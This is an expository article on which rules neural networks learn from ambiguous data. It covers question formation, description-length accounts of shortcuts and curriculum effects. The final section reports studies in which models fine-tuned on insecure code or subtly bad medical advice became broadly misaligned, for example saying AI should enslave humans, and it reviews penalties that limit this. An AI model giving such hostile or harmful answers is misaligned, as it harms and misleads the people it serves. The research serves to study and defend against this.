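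Degree selects the shortcut less directly, because the selection depends on rounding. As exact functions with answers 0 and 1, the intended rule and the shortcut both have degree 5, and `sum(x)in(1,4)`, which is wrong on every hard string, has degree 4. The prediction therefore applies to a network that learns the lowest-degree real-valued fit and whose output we then round.

These are calculations, and a real network might behave differently. In the closest experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained an ordinary multi-layer network on the parity of 15 bits, using only strings with a limited number of ones. The lower the limit, the more the network relied on low-degree terms and the less on the full product. But the preference for low degree sometimes disappeared when every bit was relevant, as all five are in our example. The prediction would be more reliable for longer strings in which only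 five of the bits affect the label.

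## Turning statements into questions by word order or by sentence structure

Degree and sensitivity both favour the shortcut on the five-bit strings, but in experiments with English sentences, some networks learn the rule that looks more complicated. The task is to turn a statement into a yes/no question. For example, "My walrus does move" becomes "Does my walrus move?" The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does" or "don't") to the front. The structural rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, so the learner has to work out which words belong to which clause.

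Both rules turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" They disagree when a relative clause separates the subject from its verb:

| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Statement | My walrus who doesn't sing does move. |
| Structural rule | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |
| Word-order rule | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |

Linguists call such sentences centre-embedded. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions made from them and still learn the structural rule, so people must have an innate bias towards structure. Other linguists dispute that such questions are rare.

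McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used this example to study the biases of neural networks. They generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words. In half of the training examples, the network had to turn a statement into a question, and in the other half it had to copy the statement unchanged. A marker at the end of the statement indicated which task to perform. The question examples never had a relative clause on the subject, so both rules fit all of them. The copy examples did include centre-embedded sentences, so the network was trained on the hard statements but never on the questions they should become.

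In the test, networks turn centre-embedded statements into questions. Researchers usually check only the first word of each question, which shows which auxiliary the network moved, because networks often garble the rest. A network that follows the structural rule scores 100%, and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%. All the networks in the question-formation experiments below started from random weights, because pretraining on ordinary text could have taught them about structure.

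### Recurrent and tree-structured networks

McCoy and colleagues first tested recurrent networks, which update an internal state after each word. They compared three kinds of recurrent unit: simple units, GRUs and the LSTMs of the previous section. They also compared networks without attention to networks that could look back at the input, choosing where to look either by location or by content. The table gives the median first-word score over 100 random starts:

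| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed on familiar sentences | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

None of these components is obviously connected with grammar, but changing them changed which rule the network learned. Unlike an LSTM, a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1. Adding this limit to the LSTM with attention by location raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing it from the corresponding GRU lowered the score from 78% to 54%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that unbounded values make it easier to count words, and therefore to follow word order.

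A second task showed that even the networks with high scores had no general preference for structure. They had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb should agree with its subject ("swims"), but in the training sentences, agreeing with the nearest noun always gave the same form. On test sentences where the two rules gave different forms, every type of recurrent network overwhelmingly made the verb agree with the nearest noun ("swim").

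Only the tree-structured network favoured the structural rule on both tasks. Its computations followed each sentence's correct parse tree, which shows how the words group into phrases. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense. With incorrect trees, its score on questions fell to 5%. An ordinary GRU that received the correct trees as brackets in the text reached only 35%. The tree-structured network could also learn the word-order rule perfectly from examples that required it, so its design made the structural rule more likely without ruling out the other. But someone had to supply the correct trees, which already contain much of the intended rule.

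### The training objective

Transformers at first looked even worse. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) reports a median score of 0.03% for ten transformers trained on the question task, compared with 32.9% for one type of GRU. The transformers also followed word order on the tense task and when negating sentences. For example, they tended to negate "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing" by putting "not" after the first "will".

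In 2023, however, Murty and colleagues found that transformers could learn the structural rule if training continued long after they had mastered the familiar sentences. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues traced the conflicting results to different training objectives. Petty and Frank had used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which trains the network to produce the output from the input. Murty and colleagues had used language modelling, which trains it to predict every word of both the statement and the question.

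Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five grammatical tasks, running each five times with different starting weights and orders of training examples. Only language modelling consistently favoured the structural rule. On English questions it averaged about 76%, and some runs reached 100%. The best alternative they found, after varying the network's size and shape, averaged 60%. It resembled language modelling but trained the network only on the words of the output. GRUs also switched to the structural rule when trained with language modelling, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

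A network can score well without having learned the structural rule. Sequence-to-sequence transformers did well on the tense task, but a third rule, "agree with the first noun", also fits both the training and the test sentences. Ahuja and colleagues examined these networks and found little sign of tree-like processing.

They also found that one network can contain both rules. After 15,000 training steps, a language model scored 30% on the test questions. Switching off some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words, produced a version that scored 100%. Switching off a different set produced a version that scored 0% but still handled familiar sentences perfectly. They could find both versions for most of training. When they added 10,000 questions that only the structural rule fits, they could no longer find a version that followed word order.

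### Copied sentences and random seeds

Language modelling pushes a network to learn from the copy examples. To predict the verb after "my walrus who doesn't sing", the network has to connect the verb with "walrus", several words earlier. A network that only has to reproduce a statement it has been given can do so without that connection. When Ahuja and colleagues removed the copy examples, the language models' score on questions dropped significantly.

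Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested which copy examples affect the rule a transformer learns. They kept the question examples the same, varied the copied statements, and trained transformers with 50 seeds on each version. None of the transformers learned the structural rule when the copied statements included no centre-embedded ones, but they strongly favoured it when all the copied statements were centre-embedded.

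Small changes near these extremes had large effects. Making just 1% of the copied statements right-branching, with any relative clause after the main verb, substantially lowered the median score. With 99% right-branching statements, the networks consistently followed word order. Removing the last 1% of centre-embedded statements brought the score to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among the four auxiliaries, so those networks had learned neither rule.

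With mixed data, the outcome depended on the random seed. Every network handled familiar sentences perfectly, but in many runs the score on test questions swung widely during training. The runs that stabilized ended near either 100% or 0%, so two networks with the same design and training data could learn opposite rules.

The variety of the copied statements also affected which rule the networks learned. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 but varied how many distinct sentence structures they contained. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks applied the structural rule only to sentences like those they had seen. Between 5 and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the structural rule. When 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, more variety in the rest made the networks commit to the word-order rule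 instead. Variety led the networks to learn a general rule, and the share of centre-embedded sentences influenced which rule they learned.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to tell which rule a network had learned without testing it on hard cases. They trained 79 transformers that differed essentially only in their seeds. All were perfect on familiar sentences, but on test questions they split into a structural group and a word-order group. Networks with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to be in the structural group. A score based on this pattern ranked a random member of that group above a random other network 76% of the time, where chance is 50%. Disabling these heads hardly changed the networks' answers, so the pattern helps predict the rule even though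 the networks don't seem to depend on these heads.

### Scoring two grammars

Ahuja and colleagues propose that language models learn the structural rule because it belongs to the simplest explanation of the whole training corpus. The word-order rule may be a simpler way to move one auxiliary, but a language model has to predict every word, and grouping words into phrases may make that easier.

To test this, they compared two kinds of grammar. A context-free grammar builds a sentence from phrases, which can contain smaller phrases, and theirs makes each verb agree with its subject. A regular grammar produces a sentence one word at a time from left to right, and theirs makes each verb agree with the most recent noun. They scored each grammar G on the data D with Bayes' rule, multiplying a prior p(G) by a likelihood p(D | G).

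The prior is the probability of arriving at G through a series of random choices:

p(G) = p(|V|) × ∏ₖ [ p(Pₖ) × p(θₖ) × ∏ᵢ p(Rₖ,ᵢ) ].

Here |V| is the number of nonterminals, symbols such as "noun phrase" that the grammar expands. Pₖ is the number of ways to expand the k-th nonterminal, θₖ contains the probabilities of those expansions, and Rₖ,ᵢ is the content of the i-th one. |V| and Pₖ each equal n with prior probability 2^−n, so each extra nonterminal or expansion halves that factor. Each expansion also lowers the prior by multiplying it by the probability of the expansion's content.

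The likelihood p(D | G) is the product of the probabilities that G gives to the sentence types in the data. A sentence type is a sequence of word categories, such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". The larger version of each grammar generates 180 types, of which 120 are common to both and form the ambiguous training set. The smaller versions generate 18 types each and share 12. For comparison, Ahuja and colleagues included a grammar that simply lists the training types and one that lets any word category follow any other. The table gives natural logarithms, so numbers closer to zero are better:

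| Grammar | Prior (120 types) | Likelihood (120 types) | Total (120 types) | Total (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Word-order | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of training types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

On the varied data, the structural grammar is more probable than the word-order grammar by odds of about 10^99 to 1. This is a difference of 229 in natural log probability, or a description about 330 bits shorter. The structural grammar has the advantage because it is smaller, with 25 nonterminals and 38 expansions compared with 41 and 63 for the word-order grammar. A structural grammar can define a phrase once and reuse it in different parts of a sentence.

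The team then trained transformers on 50,000 sentences made from each set of types. With 120 types, the networks made the main verb agree with its subject in nearly 100% of test sentences. With 12 types, they did so in about 50%, showing no preference. The best grammar for the 12 types allows any order and doesn't favour either rule, so Ahuja and colleagues consider this result consistent with their account too.

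### Is structure the simpler explanation?

The experiments by Qin and colleagues give the best evidence that the rest of the corpus matters. The question examples stayed the same, but changing the copied statements reversed the rule that networks applied to questions. How simple each rule is for the question examples alone can't explain the reversal. But the effect of adding 1% right-branching statements is harder to explain. The question examples already contained such sentences, so a few hundred more should hardly change which grammar is simpler.

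The grammar scores also depend on counting each sentence type only once, although the networks were trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 417 for each of the 120 types. When each type counts once, the word-order grammar fits the data better by 23, and the structural grammar wins only because its prior is better by 252. If each type counts 11 times, the word-order grammar overtakes the structural one. At about 94 times or more, the list of memorized types beats both. The choice of particular words doesn't affect this comparison, because it adds the same amount to each grammar's score. The training objective counts every sentence, so the account needs a reason why the network's preferences should follow types instead, even if repeated examples of a type reveal nothing new about grammar.

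Ahuja and colleagues tried 49 settings of the prior, and the structural grammar beat the word-order grammar on the varied data in all of them. They also ran an automated search for better versions of both grammars, which reduced the structural grammar's lead from 229 to 67. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on the choice of prior or the details of the handwritten grammars, but they don't address the counting problem.

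The result for 12 types is also ambiguous. If we compare only the two rules, the structural grammar is ahead by 17, or about 24 million to 1, yet none of the transformers preferred it, and those with two layers followed word order. The search partly explains this mismatch, because the improved version of the structural grammar for this data no longer enforced the structural rule.

Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation, based on two datasets. They scored grammars for verb agreement but not for questions, which would require a more complex kind of grammar that generates pairs of sentences. The idea that the structural rule gives the shorter description of the question corpus is therefore still untested.

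Qin and colleagues object that the account doesn't explain why networks learn the word-order rule first, or why different seeds lead to different rules. If networks learned rules in proportion to their Bayesian probability, as they roughly did in the experiments on handwritten digits, odds anything like 10^99 to 1 would mean that different seeds almost never led to different rules.

The network's design also matters. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave transformers a stack, a memory that retrieves the newest item first and so suits nested clauses. Their best version for questions could track many possible parses at once. Trained on the same kind of ambiguous data, without parse trees, it gave the complete structural question an average probability of 32%, whereas earlier networks typically got no complete questions right. A plain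 transformer usually began with the correct auxiliary, but its complete questions followed the word-order rule more often than the structural one, so first-word scores can exaggerate how well a network has learned the structural rule. On a version of the tense task, even the transformers with stacks favored agreement with the nearest noun.

DuSell and Cotterell note that simplicity always depends on how the learner represents its hypotheses, much as the length of "grue" depends on the language. Li and colleagues, for example, trained transformers on strings of brackets that fitted both "the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal" and "the brackets are properly nested". Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours one kind of simplicity, made two-layer transformers more likely to learn the nesting rule but one-layer and three-layer transformers more likely to learn the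 counting rule.

Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay behaved more like quus. They classified familiar strings correctly but judged unfamiliar ones by the first bracket alone, a rule that misclassifies half of the unbalanced training strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned this rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

Indirect evidence can also guide models trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text after splitting up noun phrases with several modifiers. The models could see "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs", but not "two fluffy dogs". They still preferred the normal order to the reverse in 70–76% of test items, depending on model size. The strength of the association between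 each modifier and its noun didn't explain the preference. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld did not test whether the normal order was part of a simpler description of the text.

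## Coloured digits and how much data displaces a shortcut

In the comparison of grammars, counting each sentence type more times shifted the preference from the shorter grammar to the one that fitted better. The same trade-off arises whenever a simple rule makes some mistakes and a more complicated rule makes fewer. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) used this trade-off to predict how many examples a network needs before it stops using a shortcut.

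### Shape, colour and watermark

Marty and colleagues trained networks on small images of handwritten digits. The network had to say whether each digit was five or more. The images contained up to three cues:

- The shape of the digit determined the label, except that the researchers could flip some labels at random.
- The digit was red or green. The images came from two sources. In one, high digits were red and low digits were green, and in the other the colours were reversed. If most images came from the first source, colour usually matched the label.
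- A watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels along the right edge, identified the source. Each source had its own set of patterns.

The intended rule uses the digit's shape, and the shortcut uses only its colour. A third, source-specific rule uses the watermark to identify the source and then predicts the label from the colour. It even predicts the flipped labels, because the researchers chose each colour after flipping the labels. But it provides no basis for predicting labels when the images come from a new source.

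### Bits for the rule and bits for the labels

Marty and colleagues model learning as two-part compression, as in the MDL principle. Describing a rule p takes L(p) bits. If the rule gives a label probability q, encoding that label takes a further −log₂ q bits, which is one bit for q = 0.5 and about 0.01 bits for q = 0.99. For N training examples, the expected total is

L(p) + N × (H + d(p)).

H is the average cost of a label for someone who knows the true label probabilities. It is above zero only if the labels are partly random. The excess d(p) is the number of extra bits per label that p needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. (It is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in bits.) H is the same for every rule, so an ideal learner minimises

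L(p) + N d(p).

The first term is fixed and the second grows with N. Let the shortcut have cost L_s and excess d_s, and let the intended rule have a higher cost L_i but a smaller excess d_i. Their totals are equal when

N = (L_i − L_s) / (d_s − d_i).

Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits and has an excess of 0.1 bits per label, while the intended rule takes 600 bits and has no excess. The two totals are equal at N = 500/0.1 = 5,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut's total is 200 bits, less than the intended rule's 600. With 10,000, the shortcut's total is 1,100 bits, and the intended rule's is smaller.

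### Easy examples and counterexamples

An excess of 0.1 bits means that the shortcut is wrong on about 1.3% of the labels, so 5,000 examples include about 65 that contradict it. If the shortcut makes no mistakes on easy cases, its excess is zero, so the totals stay at 100 and 600 bits however many easy examples we add, and the learner never switches. This restates the earlier result about posterior odds, with the 500-bit gap corresponding to prior odds of 2^500 to 1.

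Among a million examples, 31 counterexamples are enough to close even a gap this large, if the intended rule gets them right. The shortcut has been right so often that it gives its answers very high probability, so each mistake takes about 16 bits to encode. (This leaves out the few bits needed to state the shortcut's error rate.) The counterexamples also need to be varied. If they were all green sevens, a learner might do better by keeping the colour rule and adding an exception for green sevens than by learning the shapes of all ten digits.

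Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why one label can be so informative. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts a label, observing that label removes ten bits of uncertainty about the rule. They also show that a rule that saves bits on a rare type of input improves the average only in proportion to how common that type is. Suppose the shortcut needs five extra bits for each hard case, and one training example in 10,000 is hard. It then needs an average of 0.0005 extra bits per example, so closing the 500-bit gap takes a million examples, of which only the 100 or so hard ones help close it.

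### When more data favour the wrong rule

In the crossover example, more data lead the learner to the intended rule, but more data can also lead it away from that rule. In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels and drew equally from both sources, so colour alone was useless. The flips give the intended rule an excess of about 0.61 bits per label, and predictable mistakes by human labellers would also give it an excess. The source-specific rule has no excess, but the network must memorize 100 watermark patterns to use it.

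An ideal learner therefore chooses the intended rule only within a window of dataset sizes. Suppose the intended rule has a small excess of 0.02 bits, the shortcut has 0.12, and a source-specific rule takes 3,600 bits to describe:

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Excess per label | Total at N = 1,000 | Total at N = 20,000 | Total at N = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.12 | 220 | 2,500 | 60,100 |
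| Intended | 600 | 0.02 | 620 | 1,000 | 10,600 |
| Source-specific | 3,600 | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

The window runs from 5,000 examples, where the intended rule overtakes the shortcut, to 3,000/0.02 = 150,000, where the source-specific rule overtakes the intended one. If the source-specific rule took fewer than 700 bits, there would be no window, and the learner would go straight from the shortcut to the source-specific rule.

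Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can keep a learner on the intended rule. But choosing the right limit requires knowing which rules are available and how complex they are. Limiting the data also doesn't help when the shortcut is perfect on easy cases, because then no amount of easy data makes the learner choose the intended rule.

### Measuring a rule's cost by prequential coding

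To test these predictions, Marty and colleagues needed L(p) for rules that exist only as trained networks. They used prequential coding, which measures a model's description length from how quickly it learns. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels for a set of images they both have. They start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure. Alice encodes the first label using her network's prediction, Bob decodes it using his, and both train their networks on it before moving to the next label. At the end, Bob has all the labels and the same trained network as Alice, although she never sent any weights.

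The total message covers both the labels and the model. Subtracting what the labels would have cost under the final network leaves an estimate of the model's cost:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [ log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ],

where pᵢ is the network before it has seen label i and p_N is the final network. If labels cost 1 bit each for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 200 and 0.1 bits after that, the model costs 0.9 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 170 bits.

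This can be far less than the size of the stored weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports compressing the labels of the MNIST digits to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length. The final network was 99.5% accurate on test images.

By this measure, a rule is simple if a particular learner picks it up from few examples. The measure doesn't require choosing a programming language, so it avoids the arbitrary choice that Goodman's riddle exposed, but the number of examples a rule needs varies with the learner. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can reduce the number needed for a complex rule by teaching the network part of what it needs in advance.

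Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give this estimate a firmer basis in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They prove that the prequential excess is, on average, at least as large as the length of a description of the trained weights, in a code that gives short names to weights that training often produces. The proof assumes that the network fits the training labels well but hasn't memorized them so thoroughly that the weights reveal them. In their tests on photographs, three of 99 networks fitted the training data so poorly that the excess was negative, which is impossible for a length. Even when the proof applies, the excess is an upper limit on the description's length, so the difference between two networks' excesses can overstate or understate the difference between their description lengths.

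### Predicted and observed switches

Marty and colleagues estimated the cost of each rule by training networks on images in which they had shuffled every cue but the relevant ones. From these costs, they calculated the dataset size at which the lowest-cost rule should change. They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes with all cues intact. To see which cue a network relied on, they shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

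The predicted and observed switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. When colour was a less reliable guide to the label, the networks switched to shape sooner, and when there were more watermarks to memorize, they kept using shape for longer. The main discrepancy was that the networks changed gradually, using a mixture of cues near the switching point. The theory predicts a sudden jump because it considers only rules that use separate cues.

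This is strong evidence for the trade-off in a small setting. The networks had two hidden layers and classified images of 32 by 32 pixels, and making the same measurements on larger networks would require a lot of retraining. The theory predicts how two cues will compete from how fast the network learns each one alone, but it doesn't explain those speeds, including why colour is quick to learn.

### Whether training finds the cheapest rule

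Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) had shown earlier, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, that a network can ignore a complex feature entirely. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature. When one feature needed a single straight boundary and the others needed several pieces, networks used only the simple one. Randomizing the others didn't change the networks' accuracy. This happened even when the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100%. Combining several separately trained networks didn't solve the problem.

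With enough data, an ideal compressor would switch to the more accurate features. A real network might not, because gradient descent doesn't always find the solution with the shortest total description. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, demonstrated this with transformers that computed parity. They designed a version of description length that gradient descent can minimise, and compared two starting points:

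| Starting weights | Bits for the model | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand to compute parity | about 870 | 100% | 100% |
| Random | about 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |

The network that worked on longer strings scored much better on the objective, but training from random weights didn't find it. A shortcut can therefore persist because the optimiser is stuck, even when the shortcut takes far more bits than the intended rule.

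### Description length as a training penalty

Most training procedures penalize large weights but not description length. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two kinds of penalty favour the same solutions. The usual penalties add up the weights' absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). The minimum description length (MDL) penalty counts the bits needed to write down the network's structure and its weights, with each weight stored as a fraction. The weight 0.1 takes few bits because it is 1/10. The smaller weight 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, which takes more bits but gets a lower L1 or L2 penalty. A network can therefore memorize data in the digits of small, precise weights, and the usual penalties do little to stop it.

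The team used six artificial languages and began the search with a network that predicted each language's next symbol with exactly the right probabilities. They then let an evolutionary search change the network's structure and weights. Gradient descent can't minimise this MDL penalty, because the penalty jumps when a weight changes slightly. The table shows how far the final network's test loss was above the best possible value:

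| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Two kinds of nested brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| A fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The other penalties let the search trade a correct rule for a better fit to the training sample. On the English fragment, the MDL penalty also cut the network's description from 870 bits to 414. When the search could change only the weights, the differences between penalties almost disappeared on the three simplest languages but remained large on the English fragment. Gradient descent with L1, L2 or no penalty also moved away from the correct solutions, though less far. Because each search started with a correct network, these experiments show which solutions the penalties preserve, but leave open whether an MDL penalty would help a network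 find the rule from scratch.

Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that the two kinds of penalty agree under certain conditions. The result covers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store every weight to a fixed precision, which prevents extra digits from carrying information. For very complex functions, the smallest weight penalty with which such a network can compute a function f is proportional to K(f)/log₂ K(f), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Minimising the weight penalty then amounts to minimising program length. But this applies to the weights with the smallest penalty that still compute f, and Musat leaves open whether training finds them.

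### Introducing exceptions gradually

The two-part total depends on which examples are in the training set but not on their order, which does matter for actual learners. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs varied in their wings, antennae and body pattern. One of these features gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two.

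Everyone saw each bug equally often over 240 trials, but in one of three orders. The team also trained one small network on each person's exact sequence. The table shows how many had learned both the rule and its exceptions by the final test:

| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, exceptions added gradually | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Mixed throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Many exceptions first, then gradually fewer | 19.4% | 29.2% |

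Starting with easy cases helped only because the exceptions came later. Early in training, networks in the first group got 21.7% of exceptions right because they applied the simple rule to them. A network whose training stopped at that point would still use the shortcut.

The first group also saw the most exceptions just before the test, which might explain its advantage. To check this, Rubruck and colleagues gave all the networks the same final block of mixed examples. The benefit of gradually adding exceptions fell from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points of accuracy on exceptions, and the harm from the reverse order disappeared. They didn't run this check on people. They had also tuned the networks' learning rate and noise to match human accuracy, so some of the resemblance in the table comes from that tuning.

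A second experiment, with 1,027 people, tested the effect of earlier learning. Half first practised on different bugs that they could sort by one feature, and half on bugs that required combining two features. Adding exceptions gradually then raised the share who learned the full rule from 41.7% to 78.8% in the one-feature group, and from 51.4% to 73.4% in the two-feature group.

Rubruck and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks, where they could examine the cause. After practice with one feature, the networks represented all eight bugs almost entirely along a single dimension, which left little trace of the features needed for the exceptions. When they froze the hidden layer so that practice couldn't compress these representations, the gradual order helped both groups of networks equally.

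## Bad medical advice and the broad rule a pretrained model learns from it

Practice with one set of cartoon bugs changed how people and networks learned to sort the next set. Language models have had far more training before they start a new task, because in pretraining they learn to predict the words of a huge body of text. A rule that would be complicated for a network with random weights may require only a small change to a pretrained network.

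### Surface and grammatical features in RoBERTa

An early test of this used RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of it on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which had seen about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, to sort sentences into two classes. Either a grammatical rule or a surface rule would sort the training sentences correctly. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither. The test sentences had one feature without the other.

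Across 20 such tasks, the models pretrained on a billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public model consistently favored grammar, though it still used the surface rule much of the time. Most of the other models could learn the grammatical rules when only those rules fitted the data, so learning grammatical features took much less pretraining than coming to favor them.

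To measure how strong the preference was, the team replaced a few training sentences with ones that only the grammatical rule fitted. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to grammar when these made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. In terms of Bayes' rule, pretraining had improved the prior odds of the grammatical rule, so fewer counterexamples were enough to overturn its rival. (The public model's text also included news and web pages, so quantity may not be the only reason it did better.)

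"Surface feature" is also too broad a category to predict which feature a model will use. The models had little bias toward classifying sentences by length, but a strong bias toward classifying them by whether they were in title case.

### Sixteen examples in a prompt

Larger language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one case, they labelled positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could depend on either sentiment or topic. They then asked the models to label positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews.

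The two models were the original GPT-3 and one that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Both nearly always used sentiment rather than features such as length or punctuation. They differed on a task where the label could depend either on whether one sentence implied another or on the kind of document the sentences came from. The original model used the kind of document in 88.5% of test cases, compared with 34.1% for the instruction-trained model. So training after pretraining can also change which rule a model tends to use.

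Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less preferred feature, either with an explicit instruction or by making half of the 16 examples contradict the preferred rule. The table shows how often the instruction-trained model followed each feature when it competed with sentiment:

| Feature | Ambiguous examples only | With an instruction | With eight counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
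| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 38.3% | 43.8% |
| Length | 1.4% | 18.9% | 23.9% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | about 15% | 2.0% |

If the labels are correct, eight counterexamples rule out sentiment as the rule, yet the model still used sentiment rather than punctuation 98% of the time. Si and colleagues suggest that models partly use the examples to recognize a familiar task. On that account, the model can switch easily from sentiment to subject because both are familiar ways to sort reviews. On average, instructions did not help the team steer the original GPT-3 towards the less usual features.

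### Two rules that fit bad medical advice

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a much broader rule than its training data require. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model never gave such answers. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, so they think the apparent intent behind the code matters.

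Other researchers found the same effect with subtly harmful answers to medical questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on such answers gave misaligned responses 26.8% of the time on 168 prompts outside medicine.

The medical examples fit both the narrow rule "give bad advice about medicine and otherwise behave as before" and the broad rule "behave badly in general" equally well. Here the medical questions are the easy cases and all other questions are the hard ones.

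Either rule could seem simpler in advance. The broad rule is shorter in English because it needs no clause about medicine, but the narrow rule leaves more of the model's behaviour unchanged. Before releasing their original results on insecure code, Betley and colleagues asked researchers how surprising they would find each outcome on a long list of possibilities. According to the announcement quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the researchers found the actual results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. Any account that calls the broad rule simpler therefore came after the result.

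### Forcing the model to learn the narrow rule

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, investigated why models learn the broad rule. They first had to find out whether a model could learn the narrow one at all. They did this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

loss on the bad medical advice + λ × (KL divergence from the original model on other topics).

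Here the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the two models' word probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty constrains the model's behavior on other topics, which the medical data don't cover. With it, the model learned to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. The network can therefore represent the narrow rule, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

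Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three ways. The broad solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss on the medical data for the same size of change to the model's parameters. It was also more stable, keeping more of its performance when they perturbed the parameters. Finally, it had a larger effect on the model's predictions on pretraining text.

A simplified calculation shows how efficiency could decide the outcome. Suppose training can change the model in two directions. One unit of change in the broad direction makes answers on every topic worse by 3, while one unit in the medical direction makes only medical answers worse, by 1. Let a and b be the amounts of change in the two directions. The training data require

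3a + b = 1.

In a linear model that starts from no change, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest a² + b², which is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Answers on other topics then get worse by 3a = 0.9, which is 90% of the effect on medical answers. Keeping other topics unchanged requires a = 0 and b = 1, a change about three times as large. The same preference for small weights favored low-degree terms in the random features model, but here the relative sizes of the required changes depend on what the network learned in pretraining.

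Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a different KL penalty, which they applied to the medical training data themselves. They also tried mixing in 5% of ordinary question-and-answer data, chosen because misaligned models found the answers much less likely than an aligned model did. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from a model with 7 billion parameters, with one training run for each method:

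| Training | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| With the KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| With 5% selected ordinary data | 1.48% | 52.35% |

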